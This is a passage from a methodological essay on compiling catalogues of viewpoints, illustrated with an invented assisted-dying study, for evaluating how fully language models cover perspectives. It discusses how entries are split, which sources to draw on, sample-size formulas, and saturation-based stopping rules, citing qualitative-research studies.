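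A model can mention nearly every aspect and still miss most perspectives if its reviews all combine the aspects in similar proportions. In the table, ranking the five models by perspectives exactly reverses their ranking by aspects, so the choice of unit can decide which model looks best. The perspective figures vary a lot from book to book, so the order of models with similar scores may not mean much, but the gap between Gemini and GPT 4.1 is large in both columns.

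The perspectives here don't quite suit a catalogue because they record what reviewers discuss and in what proportions, not what they conclude. The scores also depend on the number of perspectives: with only five per book, each one missed lowers the score by 20 percentage points. Majer and colleagues checked the sentence clusters by having GPT 4.1 pick out one sentence that came from elsewhere. It succeeded between 72.4% and 94.6% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so the clusters were fairly coherent. But in one of the errors they print, a reviewer who couldn't see why a book was on so many "Top Read" lists is in the same cluster as reviewers urging everyone to read it.

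### Splitting comments into single claims

Several recent evaluations use a smaller unit. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on public comments about proposed U.S. regulations, extracts claims that must each be complete and make sense alone. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* describes PLURALEVAL, a benchmark that extracts single opinions from crowd discussions and then clusters them. Small units are easier to match with a model's answer because the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a partly stated view counts.

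However, the number of claims depends on the extractor's instructions. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulations, includes judgments, claims about causes and claims about what people should do. It leaves out practical advice, descriptions of the speaker, and factual statements that contain no evaluation. Applied to assisted dying, this rule would probably drop "it already happens in secret", which is half the reason for the fifth view, and reduce the 17 claims to 16.

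The number of entries in a catalogue also depends on the rule for merging arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares essays by people and by models, groups smaller arguments only when a judge finds them equivalent. A looser rule, such as grouping arguments "on the same theme", would produce fewer entries from the same essays.

Splitting views into claims also separates conclusions from their reasons. A model's answer could mention all 17 claims, attach the reasons to the wrong conclusions, and still score 1.0. Views that take longer to explain also get more entries. The fifth view contributes three claims, while the sixth contributes only one that no other view shares, although the sixth may have far more supporters.

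### What splitting does to a score

When every entry has equal weight, splitting one view into two entries can change a score even if nobody's opinion has changed. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about systems that combine several components with equal weights.

Suppose the compiler splits the seventh view, the risk of pressure, into pressure from relatives and a patient's own sense of being a burden, making ten entries. The two model answers compared earlier tied at 5/9, or 0.56. If the first mentions only pressure from relatives and the second mentions both kinds, they now score 5/10 (0.50) and 6/10 (0.60). The split alone breaks the tie, since the answers and the 60 replies are unchanged.

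In general, suppose an answer covers *m* of *n* entries and the compiler divides one entry into *k* parts. The new score is:

- (*m* + *k* − 1) / (*n* + *k* − 1) if the answer covers every part
- *m* / (*n* + *k* − 1) if the answer covers none of them

With *m* = 5, *n* = 9 and *k* = 5, the score rises to 9/13, or 0.69, if the compiler divides a view that the answer covers in full. It falls to 5/13, or 0.38, if the compiler divides one that the answer omits. In both cases a single view now accounts for five of the 13 entries, so its share of the score has grown from 11% to 38%. (Splitting also creates more entries with only one known holder, which tends to raise estimates of how many views remain unseen.)

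Weighting each view by the share of people who hold it limits the distortion caused by splitting one view into two. If 12% of people hold the seventh view and it is split into views held by 7% and 5%, an answer that covers both still gets credit for 12%.

Voting theorists know the problem as independence of clones. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) explains that running many similar candidates should not affect who wins. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) traces the idea to a 1987 work by Tideman and applies it to social media, where someone can post thousands of slightly different versions of one message. One of the paper's rules gives each class of interchangeable items the same total weight and splits it equally among the items in that class. In the assisted-dying catalogue, the two kinds of pressure would each count for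 1/18 and the other eight views for 1/9 each. The answer that mentions both kinds would score 0.56 again, and the one that mentions only relatives would score 0.50. Splitting the view further could not raise either score above 0.56.

This remedy still requires someone to decide which entries belong together. Berriaud and colleagues argue that no single threshold can reliably separate copies from independent messages, because similarity is a matter of degree. Their full method therefore averages the weights over a range of thresholds, but it assumes that a measure of distance has already been chosen. The compiler of a catalogue would have to choose that measure, and one that ignores stance would treat opponents as copies of each other.

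### A test for splitting

A better way to settle a doubtful case is to ask the holders of each view whether they would accept the other as a statement of their own. If both groups say yes, the two views belong in one entry; otherwise they need separate entries.

The question must cover the whole view, including the reason for it. Someone who thinks a person's life is their own may well agree that medicine cannot relieve all suffering at the end. But that isn't why they support assisted dying, and they would not accept a law limited to the terminally ill. Views 1 and 2 are therefore separate entries. "Patients should control their own deaths" and "the choice belongs to the individual" form one entry, because supporters of each would accept the other as their own view. The stance list fails the test because it puts views 2 and 4 together under "conditional", though supporters of view 2 will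 not accept view 4 as their own.

Asking each person whether they accept the other's statement matters because a vague statement is easy to accept. Nearly everyone who fears pressure from relatives could accept "people might feel pushed into it", but someone who wrote that vaguer sentence might reject the version about relatives. If they do, the compiler can keep the narrower statement as a separate entry or ask them what they had in mind.

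Chains of small differences are harder to sort into entries. People who hold A may accept B as a description of their view, and people who hold B may accept C, while people who hold A reject C. Putting all three in one entry would give some people a description they have already rejected. The compiler should therefore divide the chain where the most people object, and publish the borderline cases.

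People who hold the same view may also answer differently, so the compiler needs a rule in advance, such as requiring two-thirds of each group to accept the other's statement. With 60 respondents and nine views, each group has fewer than seven people on average, and the result could reverse if two or three of them changed their answers. With 30 entries, each would have only two people on average, too few for a two-thirds rule to mean much. The researchers would show holders of the seventh view one statement about relatives and another about being a burden. Until then, the view stays a single entry that describes both kinds of pressure.

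## Choosing sources and the number of people to ask

In the invented example, 2% of adults want assisted dying to be legal but not to involve doctors. For that view to enter the catalogue, the researchers must reach someone who holds it, that person must be willing to say it, and a coder must notice that it differs from the other views. *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (Van Rijnsoever, 2017) breaks down the chance of observing a code in much the same way. Asking more people makes it more likely that one of them holds the view, but it doesn't help if those who hold it keep quiet or the question gives them no room to explain. The compiler therefore has to choose where to look before deciding how many people to ask.

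### What each source tends to miss

Interviews suit a catalogue because the interviewer can ask people for their reasons. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) reports that extensive follow-up questions can produce more themes from fewer interviews, while superficial interviews soon stop producing anything new. A researcher who doesn't follow up could therefore easily think a catalogue is complete when it isn't. The paper puts the minimum for finding most themes at nine interviews, but cites estimates of 30 to 67 for interviews over the web. It also notes that people speak more freely in focus groups about sensitive health issues, but less freely about politically sensitive topics such as justice. Assisted dying is both a health issue and a political one, so it would be safer to use individual interviews as well as focus groups.

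Interviewers often find new people through earlier interviewees, a method called snowball sampling. In *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, Sim, Saunders and colleagues (2018) warn that people recruited this way are almost certain to raise related themes. For example, if the first interviewee is a hospice volunteer, the tenth may well be one too.

A representative survey reaches people no interviewer would think to invite. But if it offers fixed answers, respondents can only choose among views the pollster already knew about. An open question removes that limit, although the replies are usually short and nobody follows them up. Sim and colleagues describe a simulation by Tran and others in which 150 respondents to an open-ended survey were enough to identify 92% of the themes in the original study. That figure doesn't account for themes the whole survey missed.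 For example, people too ill to take part may have views on assisted dying that healthy respondents don't share.

Online forums offer far more text, and some people may write anonymously what they would not tell an interviewer. However, Nie and colleagues point out that sarcasm and ambiguity make Reddit comments hard to label. The way researchers select comments can also remove rare views. For each topic in PERSPECTRA, Nie and colleagues took the 20 most relevant threads and up to 100 comments from each, ranked by upvotes minus downvotes. This did little harm because they wanted natural phrasing, but a compiler who copied the method would lose the least popular comments in every long thread. They then matched the comments to opinions already on the debate site Kialo, so a view missing from Kialo could not enter the dataset.

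Kialo has a different gap, because its for-and-against format leaves no obvious place for the view that assisted dying should be legal but should not involve doctors. Someone could enter "a healer should not also end lives" as a reason against legalisation, and readers would not learn that some people who say this want assisted dying to be legal. The opinions that Nie and colleagues collected average 14 words, so they rarely have room for such conditions. Each topic had between four and 18 opinions, and that number may reflect how many users took an interest as much as how many views exist.

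Published arguments are a good source of rare views with developed reasons. *Argument Collapse* includes 1,039 short essays by writers whom the *New York Times* invited to 195 debates, about five per debate. In comparisons of up to five essays from the same debate, 65.3% of the main arguments had no close match among the others, so one more writer would probably have added another argument. But editors choose these writers, and the writers have a professional reason not to repeat each other. On yes-or-no questions, 76.1% of the essays took a strong stance and only 7.2% were neutral, so a catalogue drawn from them would probably contain few views from people who feel torn.

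Poole-Dayan and colleagues' OvertonBench is built mainly on surveys, and PLURALEVAL mainly on crowd discussions. Benchmarks like these have the same gaps as their sources.

### Lists written by language models

Asking a language model for the list is much cheaper. In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how many distinct perspectives the models of the time could produce. They gave GPT-4 a statement such as "It's good to be a hard worker" and asked for opinions on both sides, each with a reason and a few "criteria", or words naming the values behind it. They asked for up to 20 opinions in small batches, used GPT-4 to group criteria with similar meanings, and counted the groups. For statements about social norms, GPT-4 produced a median of eight groups for agreeing and seven for disagreeing.

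Hayati and colleagues also paid crowd workers to write at least three opinions for each side. One person usually produced fewer groups of criteria than GPT-4, but two or more people usually produced at least as many. The content of the lists differed too. Among the most frequent criteria, GPT-4's overlap with people's was about 46% for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. The crowd workers were mostly white and educated to bachelor's level, so matching their opinions would not show that a list covers the public's views. Hayati and colleagues say that their method does not give an exhaustive list and that they had not compared the results with real-world opinion.

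*Argument Collapse* makes a closer comparison with newer models. It asked five models from different companies to vary their central claims as widely as possible, with each model writing as many essays as there were human writers in a debate. A single model recovered between 50% and 55% of the distinct human arguments, and pooling all five raised this to 73.9%. The pooled essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made.

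These figures don't show that models are worse than people at listing views. A fresh panel of five human writers might also recover only half of the first panel's arguments, because writers in the same debate seldom repeat each other. A model asked for 50 essays might recover more than one asked for five, and models released since the study may do better. The difference between shared and one-off arguments is more worrying for a compiler, because other sources also tend to miss rare views. Majer and colleagues likewise found that model-written book reviews underrepresented rarer perspectives.

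Model-written lists also include arguments that may have no supporters. Depending on the model, between 40% and 52% of the varied arguments about the *New York Times* debates had no close match in the human essays. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, one model argued that sterilisation prevents authentic human connection. None of the nine human writers said this, though nine essays are too few to show that nobody believes it.

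Asking a model for a particular view doesn't always produce it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) assigned an agreeing, a disagreeing and a diplomatic stance to three models. On sensitive questions, some responses drifted towards hedged or non-committal positions whatever stance the model had been given. A compiler who asked for the case for an outright ban on assisted dying might get a cautious discussion of safeguards instead.

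Using a second model to remove weak entries could narrow the list further. All six automatic evaluators in *Argument Collapse* tended to prefer essays with common arguments to those with unique ones. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people, especially for perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the judge.

A model-written list can also inflate scores when evaluators use it to grade similar models. Suppose interviews find nine views on assisted dying, and a model lists only seven of them. A similar model that gives the same seven would score 7/7 on the model's list but 7/9 on the interview list. The compiler can still use a model-written list as a set of leads, adding an entry only after finding a person who holds the view.

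### The chance of meeting a view

If the compiler can draw people at random from the chosen population, the chance of meeting a view depends on *p*, the share of the population that holds it, and *n*, the number of people the researchers ask. This assumes for now that everyone who holds the view says so and that the coders recognise it.

The chance that one random person does not hold the view is 1 − *p*. If the population is large, the draws are practically independent, so the chance that none of the *n* people holds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore:

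1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 5% view and 59 people, this gives 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95%. To find the number of people needed for a chosen chance *c*, rearrange the formula:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the compiler rounds the result up. For a 95% chance of finding a rare view, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

A single holder may not be enough. As van Rijnsoever notes, people sometimes give false information by accident, for strategic reasons or because it sounds acceptable, and hearing something more than once guards against this. The compiler also needs more than one holder to test whether a written entry is fair. The chance that exactly one person in the sample holds the view is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the *n* people could be the one who holds it. Subtracting this as well gives the chance of meeting at least two holders:

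1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offer a planning tool based on this kind of calculation. The user chooses the prevalence of the rarest theme worth finding, the number of times it should appear, and the chance of achieving that. An 80% chance of finding at least two instances of a theme with 10% prevalence requires 29 people. That sample also gives a 95% chance of finding the theme at least once.

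| Share who hold the view | People needed for an 80% chance of one holder | People needed for a 95% chance of one holder | Chance of one or more holders among 60 people | Chance of two or more holders among 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | over 99% | 99% |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 95% | 81% |
| 2% | 80 | 149 | 70% | 34% |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 322 | 598 | 26% | 4% |

If the 60 people in the assisted-dying study were a random sample, they would very probably include someone with any given view that 5% of people hold. The chance of finding both the fourth view, which 2% hold, and the ninth, which 3% hold, was about 59%. The three undiscovered views could easily have been missed, because even if 1.5% of people hold one of them, there was a 40% chance that none of the 60 did.

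The table is too optimistic if some people keep their views to themselves. Guest and colleagues point out that someone who does not express a theme in an open interview has not necessarily rejected it. If 5% of people hold a view but only half of them mention it, the compiler should use 2.5% in the formula. Asking 59 people then gives a 78% chance of hearing the view, and a 95% chance requires asking 119. If nobody who holds the view agrees to take part, no sample size will be large enough.

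### Why rarity matters more than the number of views

The figures so far are for one view at a time. If 5% of people hold each of ten views, asking 59 people gives a 95% chance of meeting any particular view but only about a 60% chance of meeting all ten. Asking 104 people raises the chance of meeting all ten to 95%. Finding ten times as many views therefore takes less than twice as many people, whereas finding a single view that is ten times rarer, held by 0.5% of people instead of 5%, takes 598 people instead of 59.

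Van Rijnsoever found the same pattern in a much larger set of simulations. They used 1,100 hypothetical populations of 5,000 "information sources", which could be people or documents. The populations contained up to 101 codes, and the average chance of observing a code at a given source ranged from 9% to 91%. Van Rijnsoever then sampled each population in three ways:

- In random sampling, every source was equally likely to come next.
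- In the "minimal information" scenario, the program also drew sources at random but discarded any that added no new code.
- In the "maximal information" scenario, it always chose a source with the largest number of codes not yet seen.

The program ran each method 500 times per population and recorded how many sources were enough to find every code in 95% of the runs. With 101 codes and an average chance below 10% of finding a given code in a source, random sampling generally needed more than 1,000 sources, the minimal scenario about 46, and the maximal scenario about 20. Random sampling needed fewer than 100 sources when the average chance was about 30%, and fewer than 50 when it was about 40%. The number of codes affected the results less than their average chance did.

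The figure of 46 excludes the discarded sources. In practice, a researcher would have to find out beforehand whether the next interviewee had anything new to say, perhaps through a short phone call, and those calls take time. The maximal scenario requires almost complete knowledge of who holds which view, which a compiler lacks. It also produced only one to three observations per code, so there was little chance to catch errors. Van Rijnsoever recommends the minimal scenario for most studies.

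These results apply differently to perspectives, because one interview can contain dozens of codes, but most people hold only one overall position on assisted dying, with one main reason. If everyone holds exactly one of twelve views, the average prevalence is 1/12, or 8.3%, which is below the lowest average in the simulations. Each additional view lowers the average further, so the number of views and their average prevalence are no longer independent.

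It also means nobody can contribute more than one new view. Someone who knew which view each person held could complete the catalogue by asking twelve people. If 0.5% of adults hold each of the three undiscovered views, a random sample would need about 800 people for a 95% chance of including all twelve views.

### Can anyone plan a sample for unknown views?

Sim and colleagues argue that formulas like these do not suit exploratory research. To use them, researchers must assume how common a theme is, but in exploratory research they don't yet know what the themes are. If they overestimate how common a theme is, the sample will be too small. Interviewing 19 people gives a 95% chance of finding a theme with 15% prevalence, but if the true prevalence is 10%, the study needs 29. The formula also requires random sampling, so researchers can't choose the next interviewee based on what they have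 just learned.

Sim and colleagues' deeper objection is that themes don't exist in people's accounts before anyone analyses them. Researchers develop themes as they work, and may redefine one halfway through a study, so that its earlier instances no longer count as the same theme. Sim and colleagues also object to treating instances as interchangeable, because one detailed interview may change the researcher's understanding more than ten brief mentions.

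The objection about prevalence is weaker when the aim is a catalogue, because Fugard and Potts let users enter the rarest prevalence they consider worth finding without naming any theme. A compiler can therefore say, "If there is a view that 5% of adults hold and would tell us, we have a 95% chance of finding it," without knowing what the view is or whether it exists. The calculation holds even when some groups are likelier than others to hold a view, provided that the researchers draw at random from the whole population. It fails if they recruit by snowball sampling, as Sim and colleagues point out.

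The objection about changing definitions is stronger. Before the researchers split the seventh view into parts with 7% and 5% support, asking 24 people gives a 95% chance of including someone who holds it. After the split, the same chance of including someone who holds the rarer part requires asking 59. A compiler therefore has to decide how finely to divide the views before relying on these numbers, and recalculate them if the divisions change. The claim that themes are constructed matters less here, because a marking scheme needs entries that a grader can count, however the researchers arrived at them.

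Sim and colleagues suggest giving funders an approximate upper limit on the number of participants and warning them that the final number will depend on the analysis. The formula is more useful for setting the minimum number needed to support a particular claim. Nine interviews, the minimum that Wutich and colleagues report for finding most themes, give only a 37% chance of including someone who holds a view shared by 5% of people. Researchers who base a catalogue on 60 random interviews cannot claim that it includes nearly every view with 1% support, however carefully they conducted the interviews. Fugard and Potts present their tool as a planning aid and do not want it to become a ritual requirement.

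### A random sample and a search for rare views

If a missing view on assisted dying is concentrated somewhere, the researchers can find it by asking fewer people if they search there than if they ask more random people, most of whom would repeat the common views. Suppose 2% of adults belong to a particular religious community, and a quarter of its members hold a view that nobody outside it holds. The view then has 0.5% support overall. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the researchers would need to ask 598 random adults, but only 11 random members of the community.

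The difficulty is knowing which community to visit, so a sensible plan for the invented study would use both methods.

For the random part, the researchers could ask 300 adults whether assisted dying should be legal, why, and what would change their minds. This would give them a 95% chance of hearing any given view that 1% of adults hold and are willing to express. If only half of the people who hold a view would express it, the researchers would have the same chance of hearing a view that 2% hold. They need to keep trying the people they first selected, because replacing those who don't respond with easier recruits would undermine the calculation.

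Alongside the survey, the researchers could set aside 40 longer interviews for people who might disagree with everything found so far. They could start with disabled people, hospice staff, members of small religious groups and people who avoid hospitals. They could also read low-ranked forum comments and published essays, and ask several language models for positions that haven't come up yet. Interviewees can also describe the views of people they disagree with. Sim and colleagues note that the methodologist Janice Morse calls such second-hand accounts "shadowed data".

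All of these are leads until the researchers speak to someone who holds the view and gives a reason for it. For example, to follow up the first model's unmatched point about regional referendums, the researchers could look for people who have campaigned for such a vote and ask whether they believe in it or support it only as a tactic. If they find one person who believes in it, they can use snowball sampling to find another, since people with an unusual view may well know others who share it.

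The researchers should code both sets of replies by the same rules and record where each view came from. They can use only the random replies to estimate how common each view is or the chances in the table. They should decide in advance when to stop searching, and report any view that comes up among the 300 random adults but not in the 40 interviews. If a retired farmer in the survey gives a reason that nobody else has given, the next few interviews should be with people in farming areas.

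## Deciding when to stop collecting

The researchers in the invented study have set aside 40 interviews for people who might disagree with everything found so far. They may hear nothing new after the fifteenth interview, or still hear new views at the fortieth, so they need a rule for when to stop. Researchers usually continue until saturation, but they rarely explain how they recognised it. Francis, Johnston and colleagues (2010), in *What is an adequate sample size?*, checked 16 months of papers in *Social Science and Medicine*. Of the 18 that mentioned data saturation, 15 claimed to have reached it, but Francis and colleagues could not tell how the teams had decided.

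Methodologists have proposed several explicit rules for when to stop, all of which track how quickly new codes appear. A compiler who wants to count perspectives instead has to adapt them.

### The share of codes found so far

Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, wanted a number that researchers could put in a budget before starting fieldwork. They used 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria at high risk of HIV, mostly through sex work. The interviews covered how the women talk about sex and how honestly people answer researchers' questions about it. They coded the transcripts six at a time, starting with Ghana, and counted the new codes in each batch.

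| Interviews | Country | New codes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Ghana | 80 | 80 |
| 7–12 | Ghana | 20 | 100 |
| 13–18 | Ghana | 5 | 105 |
| 19–24 | Ghana | 2 | 107 |
| 25–30 | Ghana | 2 | 109 |
| 31–36 | Nigeria | 2 | 111 |
| 37–42 | Nigeria | 0 | 111 |
| 43–48 | Nigeria | 1 | 112 |
| 49–54 | Nigeria | 1 | 113 |
| 55–60 | Nigeria | 1 | 114 |

"How Many Interviews Are Enough?" concluded that saturation had mostly occurred by interview 12. Later accounts disagree about whether the first 12 interviews contained 88% or 92% of the codes, and the paper gives both figures. The 100 codes found by then were 92% of the 109 from Ghana and 88% of the 114 from both countries. Guest, Namey and Chen mixed up the two totals when they wrote that 92% of all 114 themes had appeared by interview 12.

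The discrepancy is small, but it reveals a flaw in the measure. Every finished dataset reaches 100%, however few people the researchers interviewed, because the total includes only the codes they found. If the fieldwork had ended after 12 interviews, the same 100 codes would have been 100% of the total. They were 92% of the total after 30 interviews and 88% after 60. In the assisted-dying study, the 60 replies would score 100% because they contain all 9 of the views found, even though 12 exist. Guest, Namey and Chen proposed a different rule partly because of this problem with a fixed denominator.

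A recent study shows how the measure can make stopping early seem justified. *Lived experience at the core* lists 39 risk-taking behaviours in bipolar disorder, drawn from interviews with 23 people. The researchers reported that 35 of the behaviours (90%) had appeared by interview 15, and they did not extend recruitment. But the other four all came from the last seven interviews, so the list was still growing shortly before the end.

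Asking when the last new code appeared is more informative. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024) reanalyzes five studies in which researchers interviewed patients or doctors online, mostly about prescription drugs.

| Study | Total interviews | 90% of codes found by interview | Last new code at interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| B | 48 | 21 | 47 |
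| C | 70 | 23 | 67 |
| D | 35 | 15 | 33 |
| E | 35 | 15 | 32 |

The five studies ran from 30 to 70 interviews, and in each one the last new code appeared within three interviews of the end. All five teams are unlikely to have stopped just as the codes ran out, so further interviews would probably have produced new codes. Wutich and colleagues cite an estimate, based on the figures in the last column, that saturation takes 30 to 67 online interviews, but that range mainly reflects how many interviews each team held.

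Most of the late codes were minor. Between 44% and 64% of the codes that first appeared after the 90% point came up in only one interview, and some were labels such as "don't know". In four of the studies, most of the late codes had been in the codebook before the analysis began. The exception was Study B, which combined patients with two unrelated conditions; 69% of its late codes were additions to the codebook. The reanalysis recommends 90% as a sufficient target, which is sensible for research on drug labels. A compiler has more reason to worry about late codes, because a view held by only one interviewee still belongs in the catalogue.

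### A run of interviews with nothing new

Under Francis and colleagues' rule, which doesn't require a total, researchers choose two numbers before they start: how many interviews to analyse first, and how many in a row must then add nothing new before they can stop. Francis and colleagues used ten and three. After the first ten interviews, they checked interviews 11 to 13, then 12 to 14, and so on, until three in a row produced no new belief.

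They first applied the rule to an existing set of interviews with 14 family doctors about treating sore throats and similar infections without antibiotics. The team that held the interviews had judged that they had reached saturation, but interview 13 had produced two new beliefs, so the rule required at least two more interviews. The team's judgement was therefore less strict than the rule, even though the rule asks for only a short run of interviews without new beliefs.

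In another study, Francis and colleagues used the rule to decide when to stop interviewing relatives of people with Paget's disease, a bone disorder, about taking a genetic test. The first ten interviews yielded 31 beliefs, interviews 11 and 12 added three, and interview 14 added one. The next three interviews added none, so the team stopped after 17 interviews, with 35 beliefs.

The same study shows that new beliefs can still appear after three interviews with nothing new. Interviews 11, 12 and 13 added nothing to the beliefs about what would make it easier or harder to take the test, but interview 14 did. A team interested only in those beliefs would have stopped after interview 13 and missed what the next one added.

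Chance makes this sort of mistake likely. Suppose the assisted-dying researchers have found views that together account for 80% of the population, leaving 20% of people whose views they haven't heard. The chance that the next three random people all hold familiar views is 0.8³, or 51%. It takes a run of 14 to bring that chance below 5%. Checking for a run after every interview also gives the researchers repeated opportunities to stop by accident. (To put a figure on what remains, they would need a statistical estimate as well as a stopping rule.)

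Some researchers accept much shorter runs. In *Development and validation of a physical literacy assessment questionnaire for college students*, the interviewer stopped after hearing nothing new from the tenth and eleventh students. If 20% of people hold views that the researchers haven't heard, two interviews in a row will miss all of those views 64% of the time.

A compiler should also restart the count whenever someone expresses a new view, even if checking that view means finding someone else who holds it. Francis and colleagues counted a belief only if at least two people mentioned it, because they wanted common beliefs for a questionnaire. In the genetic-testing study, this excluded nine of the 44 beliefs they had identified. If the assisted-dying researchers did the same, they could hear a new view in the last three interviews and still stop, because nobody else had expressed it yet.

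### New codes as a share of a base

Guest, Namey and Chen's rule allows a small amount of new information and states how much. It has three settings:

- The *base size* is the number of interviews at the start whose codes form the denominator.
- The *run length* is the number of later interviews in which the researchers count new codes.
- The *new-information threshold* is the largest share of new codes, compared with the base, that still counts as saturation.

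Suppose the assisted-dying researchers choose a base of four interviews and a run of two. The first four interviews yield 20 codes, such as "fear of pressure on the old", and the next four add 3, 1, 0 and 0 new codes. Each run starts one interview after the previous run started, so the runs overlap.

| Run | New codes in the run | Share of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews 5 and 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4/20 = 20% |
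| Interviews 6 and 7 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1/20 = 5% |
| Interviews 7 and 8 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0/20 = 0% |

With a threshold of 5%, the researchers can stop after interview 7. They report saturation at 5⁺², meaning that it occurred at interview 5 and they held two more to confirm it. With a threshold of 0%, they stop after interview 8 and report 6⁺². Because the base does not grow, later interviews can't change the percentages already calculated. Readers can also see how strict the test was.

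If a ninth interview would have added two codes, neither version of the rule would have revealed it. Guest, Namey and Chen acknowledge that researchers can never know what the next five interviews would have added. To see how much the rule tends to miss, they applied it to three existing collections of interviews: 40 with African American men about seeking health care, 48 with mothers about medical risk in pregnancy, and 60 with women in Kenya and South Africa at higher risk of HIV. For each collection, they drew 10,000 random samples of interviews in random order, noted where the rule would have stopped, and compared the codes found by then with all the codes in the collection. The median results for a base of four were:

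| Rule | Men's health care | Mothers and pregnancy | Women in Kenya and South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, run of two | 6 interviews, 78% of codes | 6 interviews, 79% | 9 interviews, 64% |
| 5% threshold, run of three | 7 interviews, 83% | 8 interviews, 82% | 12 interviews, 71% |
| 0% threshold, run of two | 11 interviews, 87% | 11 interviews, 87% | 12 interviews, 69% |
| 0% threshold, run of three | 14 interviews, 90% | 14 interviews, 89% | 16 interviews, 76% |

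The interview counts leave out the two or three interviews in the confirming run. A larger base made almost no difference.

Among the women in Kenya and South Africa, who varied more than the people in the other collections, even the strictest rule typically stopped with about a quarter of the known codes unfound. The rule and the number of interviews look much the same across the columns, so a reader who saw only "16⁺³ at 0%" would not know that this result was less complete than the others. The samples could include the same interview twice, which probably made the rules stop slightly early. On the other hand, the percentages are based only on codes found in the full collection, so they don't count anything that all 60 interviews missed.

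Guest, Namey and Chen suggest that the rule corrects for differences in how finely researchers divide their codes, because splitting a code affects both the new codes and the base. This works less well when researchers count perspectives. If each person holds one view, the four interviews in the base can yield at most four perspectives, so a single new one is at least 25% of the base. The 5% and 0% thresholds give the same result until the base contains 20 perspectives. The compiler's only real choice is the length of the run, and a run of two or three interviews is too short.

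### Where the figure of 9 to 17 interviews comes from

Researchers often cite an expected number of interviews instead of applying a rule. The best-known range comes from *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022), which reviewed 23 articles, 17 that tested saturation on real data and 6 that used statistical models. Apart from a few outliers, the interview studies reached saturation at 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 to 13. The focus group studies, again apart from outliers, needed 4 to 8 groups.

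The agreement is striking because the studies used different rules, but many of the studies covered similar people and topics. Of the 16 articles that Hennink and Kaiser compared, 14 concerned health. Of the 22 datasets, 18 came from fairly uniform groups, such as patients with the same disease. Hennink and Kaiser warn against confidently applying the numbers to other kinds of sample or to studies with broader aims.

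The studies behind the range also defined "saturation" differently. Many defined it as the point at which researchers had found about 90% of the codes in the finished dataset, which again relies on a fixed denominator. One figure in the range, 14 interviews, comes from the study of family doctors. Hennink and Kaiser list that study as reaching saturation, although Francis and colleagues found that it had failed their rule.

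The review can't show how much a varied sample raises the number of interviews needed, since only three of its interview datasets came from varied groups. Two reached saturation at 16 interviews and one at nine, and Hennink and Kaiser saw no clear pattern. In one of the two that took 16, the collection from Kenya and South Africa, the rule was typically met with only 76% of the codes found.

The outliers that Hennink and Kaiser excluded are more relevant to a catalogue. One study needed up to 24 interviews because its aim was meaning saturation, a full understanding of each code. Another, *How many interviews are enough to identify metathemes* (Hagaman and Wutich, 2017), examined how 132 people at four sites in different countries understood water problems. Within a fairly uniform site, 16 or fewer interviews were enough to find the common themes, but finding the nine broad themes that all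 the sites shared took 20 to 40.

Wutich and colleagues explain that these 20 to 40 interviews are *per site*. Twenty interviews at each site, or 80 across the four sites, were enough to find every shared theme at least once. Finding each theme three times took up to 39 per site. Unexpectedly, the more varied sites needed fewer interviews than the more uniform ones, a result that Wutich and colleagues say needs replication. The study is also an imperfect guide for a compiler because it looked for themes the sites shared, while a catalogue should also include views found at only one site.

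There is still little agreement about which factors should determine the number, as *How Many Interviews Do I Need?* (2026) notes.

### Finding the common items or finding all of them

Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, examined 28 sets of lists in which 1,147 respondents had named everything they could think of on topics such as fruits, holidays and things that mothers do. They defined saturation as the point where one more person would be expected to add less than one new item. The median estimate for reaching it was 75 people, with a range from 15 for one set on fruits to 194 for one on industries. Only five of the 28 sets had enough respondents to reach saturation. Fewer people may be enough if researchers only want the most common ideas.

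Weller and colleagues suggest aiming for "salient" items instead, which they defined as items that at least 20% of the first 20 people named. In 26 of the 28 sets, the first ten people had already named at least 95% of these items. But those ten were among the 20 who determined which items were salient, which made the test easy to pass. If exactly four of the 20 name an item and the order is random, the first ten will miss it only about 4% of the time. Ten new people would miss an item with 20% prevalence about 11% of the time.

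A 20% cut-off would also leave very few views to catalogue. If each person holds one view, at most five views can have 20% support each, so the assisted-dying catalogue would lose at least four of its nine entries.

When Weller and colleagues kept only the first three items on each list, the median estimate for saturation fell from 75 people to 16. The lists also became much less useful, because the first ten people now supplied only 53% of the salient items. Superficial interviews can therefore satisfy any of these stopping rules too early.

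### When everyone interviewed comes from one camp

None of these rules can show whether the researchers have missed a group of people. Suppose the researchers begin by interviewing members of a campaign to legalise assisted dying, who between them hold views 1, 2, 3 and 5. The first ten members express all four views and the next three add no new ones, which satisfies Francis and colleagues' rule. But the researchers haven't spoken to any opponents of legalisation. Their list contains four of the twelve existing views, so its completeness is 0.33, and interviewing another hundred campaign members would not raise it.

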